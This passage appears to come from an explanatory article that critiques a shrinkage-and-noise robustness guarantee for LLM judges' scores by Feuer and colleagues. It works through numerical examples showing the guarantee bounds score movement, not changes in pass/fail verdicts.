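With δ = 0.01, the limit must be more than 14 times the typical movement. The method can meet this condition by pulling all scores toward a central value, which reduces Δ in proportion. It then adds random noise.

The guarantee comes from shrinking the scores. The theorem sets only a maximum for the noise, so the guarantee would hold without any. But shrinking is a monotone correction. If it reduces distances from a centre of 6 to a tenth, a 9 becomes 6.3, a 3 becomes 5.7, and a pass mark of 7 becomes 6.1, so the same answers pass as before, apart from any changes caused by the noise. The guarantee therefore limits how many points the scores can move, but not how many verdicts can change.

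Feuer and colleagues tested four judges, including GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B, on a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot queries. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61–99% with the judges' original rankings. The correlation measures how much of the original judgment survived, and Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy. The guarantee applies only to the batch of items and the kinds of change that the user measured. It covers an unknown bias only if that bias has an effect no larger than the measured effects.

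They did not test changes to an example in the prompt, which would be a demanding case because a new example can move every score at once. If it moved each of 500 scores by 0.6 points, as in the teacher's prompts, Δ would be 0.6 × √500, or about 13.4. With δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.5, a limit that Feuer and colleagues used, the method would have to shrink the scores by a factor of nearly 400, so a scale from 1 to 10 would span about two hundredths of a point.
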